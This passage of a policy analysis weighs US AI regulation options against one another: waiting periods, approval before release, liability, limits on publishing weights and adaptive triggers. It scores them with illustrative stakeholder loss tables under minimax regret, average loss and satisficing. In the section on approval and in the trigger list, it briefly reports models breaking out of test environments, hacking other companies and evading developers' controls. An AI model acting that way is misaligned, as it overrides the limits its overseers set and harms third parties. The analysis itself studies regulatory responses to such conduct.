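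Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. Amodei wants the law to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days.

Stakeholder C loses if measures like these are too weak, and G loses if they delay useful technology. The table shows estimates of how long several of these measures would delay advanced AI, taken from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Lifland, Larsen and Dean write for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan used.

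| Measure | Estimated postponement | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research, 4 weeks for AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
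| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work | Lifland |
| Limiting research on capabilities to 15% of computing power | About a year for the rapid takeoff in AI progress | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies keep complying with them as AI improves. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's. They say waiting periods have a modest effect because researchers continue with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

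Measured only in days, the pretraining delay looks like a poor tradeoff. It might make customers wait six weeks longer for Anthropic's next model while postponing dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The 14-day wait would not delay the release of a finished model, because it applies only to research on later models. But Anthropic did not present the pretraining delay mainly as a way to postpone capabilities. If six weeks of work make the weights much harder to steal, C's loss falls even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date, and none of these estimates would include that benefit.

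G's loss from the delay is probably small too. Amodei says that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so customers can turn to a rival. Longer slowdowns would cause larger losses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction, but to fill in G's column, an analyst would need to know how much of this a month's delay would forgo. The loss also depends on what a slowdown restricts. In an example from Larsen and Dean, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. People who want cheap access to today's models might welcome that, but someone waiting for a cure that only a better model could find would not.

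Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants AI research to stop as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. The AI Futures Project would like to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

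Much of this disagreement is factual. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, while Lifland thinks learning to align superintelligent AI will take many years. Another dispute is about what one country can achieve alone. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say competition pressures companies and countries not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

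The metrics differ on whether a compromise between disclosure and a pause is best. Suppose a slowdown of strength *x*, between 0 and 1, moves every loss in the invented table a fraction *x* of the way from its value under disclosure to its value under the pause. C's regret in future 2 is then 60 − 60*x*, and G's regret in future 1 is 75*x*. The largest regret is smallest at about *x* = 0.44, where both are about 33. Average loss rises steadily from 37.5 with no slowdown to 40.8 with a full pause, so a planner who minimises average loss would not slow down. With somewhat different numbers, that planner would choose a full pause, but as long as losses change in a straight line, the average is always lowest at one end or the other.

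Under satisficing, any strength from 0.5 to 0.6 satisfies all three stakeholders if they each accept losses of up to 50, but no strength does if they accept only 45.

### Approval or disclosure

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress that would regulate the most advanced AI models. None was law at the time of the comparison, December 4, 2026. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

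| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |
| Liability | – | – | Developers pay for unintended actions their models take against others |
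| Limits on pace | – | – | The regulator can require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Of the three, FRONTIER is closest to the disclosure row in the illustration, but it is stricter because disclosure alone would not let anyone block a model. MONITOR is close to approval. SAFE AI combines approval with some liability and the possibility of a slowdown.

Supporters of stricter rules point to recent accidents. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of SAFE AI, complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups say in a September letter to the Senate that transparency won't be enough without binding standards.

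These incidents are good evidence that developers do not always control their models. They are weaker evidence for requiring approval before release, because the models escaped during testing, before a rule that applied only at release would have taken effect. SAFE AI would cover more of the danger by testing models before a company's own staff use them, though even that might not prevent an accident during the test.

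How much G loses under approval depends on how long the regulator takes and how often it blocks a safe model. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so the extra delay might be smaller than the illustration's gap between disclosure and approval suggests.

Approval also depends on tests that may not work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the evaluations, audits and comparable transparency reports in OpenAI's proposed federal framework rely on methods that don't yet exist. This is a problem for disclosure too, but under an approval policy, a bad test can lead a regulator to block a safe model or clear a dangerous one.

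The table can show how reliable the tests need to be. Suppose C's loss under approval in future 2 is 45 if the tests recognise the danger and 80, the same as under disclosure, if they don't. If the tests work with probability *r*, C's expected loss is 80 − 35*r* and C's regret is 60 − 35*r*. Liability's largest regret is 45, so approval's is lower only if *r* is above 43%. A legislator could ask the people who design the tests whether *r* is that high, which is an easier question than whether approval is a good policy.

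Timing is another weakness. Under SAFE AI, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. None of the slowdowns in the earlier table would create a delay that long.

### Publishing model weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and change it, including by removing the developer's safeguards. C worries about help with weapons and cyberattacks, and H about fraud and abusive images. Restricting publication would take free, adaptable models away from G. It would also leave fewer people in control of the most capable systems, which anyone who objects to concentrated power would count as a loss. C might lose too, because outside researchers use open weights to look for flaws.

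The case for restricting an open model depends on its marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with it beyond what they could do with closed models, older open models and a search engine. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently, and recommended monitoring instead. Models have become far more capable since. A comment published with the *Pacing the Frontier* statement reports that leading AI agents can now discover and exploit vulnerabilities in real software.

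An American restriction might only have a temporary effect. Amodei estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months, and several Chinese developers publish their weights. If comparable weights appear within a year, C's gain and G's loss from the restriction would both last about a year. Thieves can also steal weights that companies keep secret.

A government can lift a restriction on publishing a model's weights, but nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. The government therefore has a reason to wait, and minimax regret can make that reason too strong. Suppose a year of testing would show whether a new model is safe or dangerous to publish. Withholding a safe model deprives its would-be users of 10 points a year, and publishing a dangerous one causes a permanent loss of 60. The largest regret is 10 for waiting and 60 for publishing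 now, so minimax regret favours waiting however unlikely the danger is, but expected loss favours publishing now if the chance of danger is below one in seven.

Suppose the year of testing is inconclusive. If the government again expects one more year to be enough, the same comparison favors waiting again. After seven years, the users of a safe model have lost 70 points, more than the 60 that the government feared. A planner who expected to learn nothing and compared publishing now with withholding for ten years would find largest regrets of 60 and 100, respectively, and would publish. As with Anderson and Zachary's two projects, a series of separate decisions can add up to a plan that the rule would have rejected.

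The plain metrics also treat a loss of 60 that lasts a month as equal to a loss of 60 that lasts forever, unless the stakeholder has already accounted for duration in the number. Stakeholders other than C can argue that the harms they fear are permanent. A few companies that gain control of a technology may be hard to dislodge, and lifting a government restriction does not help patients who have already died waiting for a treatment.

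### Present harms and catastrophes

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of the complaint by Gebru and her co-authors that talk of the far future distracts people from present harms. In three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present harm or beneficial. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which already worried them more.

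That is fairly strong evidence of what the public thinks after reading headlines, but it doesn't show how legislators spend their time or how regulators spend their budgets.

In June 2026, a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers while freezing state laws on AI development for three years. Unions and consumer advocates objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. The lawyer Charlie Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

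H could fairly complain that protecting C would have left H worse off. The drafters created that tradeoff by putting both measures in one bill, not because money or staff were short, and later drafters undid it. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the first version of the FRONTIER Act, in July, still aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. By December, the revised version and its two rivals all left stronger state laws in place.

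Other signs suggest that advocates can support both causes together. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen signed the same September letter as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which focus on catastrophe. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft bill to help people harmed by AI sue its developers, released the same day as a Senate framework for catastrophic risks. But enforcing two laws takes far more resources than publishing two proposals. Researchers would have to track the budgets and staff of regulators and funders over several years to find out whether one cause crowds out the other in practice.

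Which metric matters depends on whether money for one cause comes out of the other. If it does, C and H have to agree on what their losses are worth or accept a rule for weighing them. If it doesn't, a government can adopt a policy for each, and the cost may fall on somebody else.

### Combining approval and liability

Suppose a government adopts both approval before release and liability for present harms. The invented losses, in the order of the table's columns, are 5, 45, 20, 30, 45 and 45. C loses as much as under approval alone, and H loses as much as under liability alone. G bears the burdens of both policies and loses more than under either alone.

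| Policy (illustration only) | Cases passed, thresholds at 45 | Largest loss | Largest regret | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and liability combined | 6 | 45 | 40 | 31.7 |
| Approval before release | 5 | 50 | 30 | 35.8 |
| Liability for present harms | 5 | 65 | 45 | 30.0 |
| Pause | 4 | 80 | 75 | 40.8 |
| Disclosure | 3 | 80 | 60 | 37.5 |

At a threshold of 45, the combined policy is the only one that everyone accepts in both futures. Its largest loss is also lower than any other policy's. But it ranks second under minimax regret, because G loses 45 in future 1 and would have lost only 5 under disclosure, a regret of 40.

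Compared with approval alone, the combined policy reduces H's loss by 25 points in future 1 and 20 in future 2, and increases G's loss by 10 points in each. The total loss falls, but the largest regret rises from 30 to 40. G can defend minimax regret as protection against a majority that keeps adding to one party's burden. H can answer that a rule is not neutral between them if it gives up a 45-point reduction in H's losses to spare G 20 points. Rescaling everyone's losses to the same range would resolve the dispute in H's favour, because the combined policy would then rank first with 0.53, ahead of liability with 0.60.

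The combined policy passes all six cases with thresholds at 45, but at 44 it passes only three and ties for last place. At 50, approval alone also passes all six. Negotiators could therefore call the combined policy the only acceptable one only if everyone's threshold fell within a narrow band.

The scores are more useful for showing what to change. The combined policy's regret of 40 comes from a single case, G in future 1, so further protection for C or H would not lower it. The drafters would do better to look for what makes G's loss so large when AI is easy to control. They might give the regulator a deadline for its decisions or exempt small developers. If that brought G's loss in future 1 below 35 without raising anyone else's, the combined policy would beat approval under minimax regret too. Reducing that loss below 30 would not improve the policy's score further, because C and G both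 have a regret of 25 in future 2.

### Policies that respond to a trigger

Drafters could also write an adaptive policy, which sets out in advance how the rules will change as people learn more about AI and which observation, called a trigger, will change them. The adaptive regulation in the lake model worked this way. Amodei's proposed waiting period is partly adaptive, since an agency could lengthen it.

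Suppose a government starts with liability alone and adds approval only if a trigger shows that AI is hard to control. If the trigger never fires in future 1 and fires promptly in future 2, the losses are 10, 45, 20, 30, 25 and 45. This policy beats approval on all three measures: it passes every case at a threshold of 45, its largest regret is 25, and its average loss is 29.2, which is also lower than liability's.

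No real trigger is that reliable. If it fails to fire in future 2, C loses 65, as under liability, instead of 45. If it fires by mistake in future 1, G loses 45, as under the combined policy, instead of 25. When regret is calculated from expected losses within each future, the largest regret stays below approval's 30 only if the trigger misses the danger in future 2 less than 25% of the time and gives a false alarm in future 1 less than 50% of the time.

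A more sensitive trigger usually produces fewer misses and more false alarms, so C and G will want different settings. If C accepts an expected loss of at most 45, C cannot tolerate any misses. With the same limit, G could tolerate a false alarm every time, but would prefer fewer.

They also have to agree on what the trigger measures. The options now under discussion are quite different:

- **Imminent harm.** Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above roughly SB 53's thresholds. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.
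- **A failed safety case.** A company argues that its model is safe, and must stop if outside auditors are not convinced.
- **Growth.** SAFE AI would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, or limit inputs to development such as computing power.

A trigger based on imminent harm would rarely give a false alarm, which suits G. But C has reason to fear that the evidence will arrive too late. The trigger would also leave out most of H's concerns, as SB 53 does. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

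Safety cases can also come too late. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares relying on them to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought. Westover also says nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore be making contested judgements while companies pressed them to approve.

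Growth is easier to observe, particularly if auditors verify how companies use their computing power, as Larsen and Dean propose, but it is less directly connected to anyone's losses. A company might build a dangerous model with little computing power, and a limit on growth would also hold back safe research.

A good procedure can narrow the argument. ARI asks for a fair and clearly defined process to prohibit, restrict or pause a model's deployment, and Amodei asks for an administrative process that avoids arbitrary, secretive decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls, given how little is known about assessing these risks. Even with a good procedure, someone has to decide whether proof that hiring software unlawfully rejects women should trigger it, as a model escaping its developer would.

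One option is to give each stakeholder a separate trigger and tighten the rules when any of them fires. H's trigger could be a rise in proven discrimination, and C's could be a failed test of control. In return, G might ask for a rule that ends the restrictions after two years in which no trigger fires. But each added trigger raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of three independent triggers has a 20% chance of firing by mistake in future 1, the chance that at least one does is 49%, just under the 50% limit. A fourth such trigger raises the chance to 59%, and approval without any triggers then has the smaller maximum regret.
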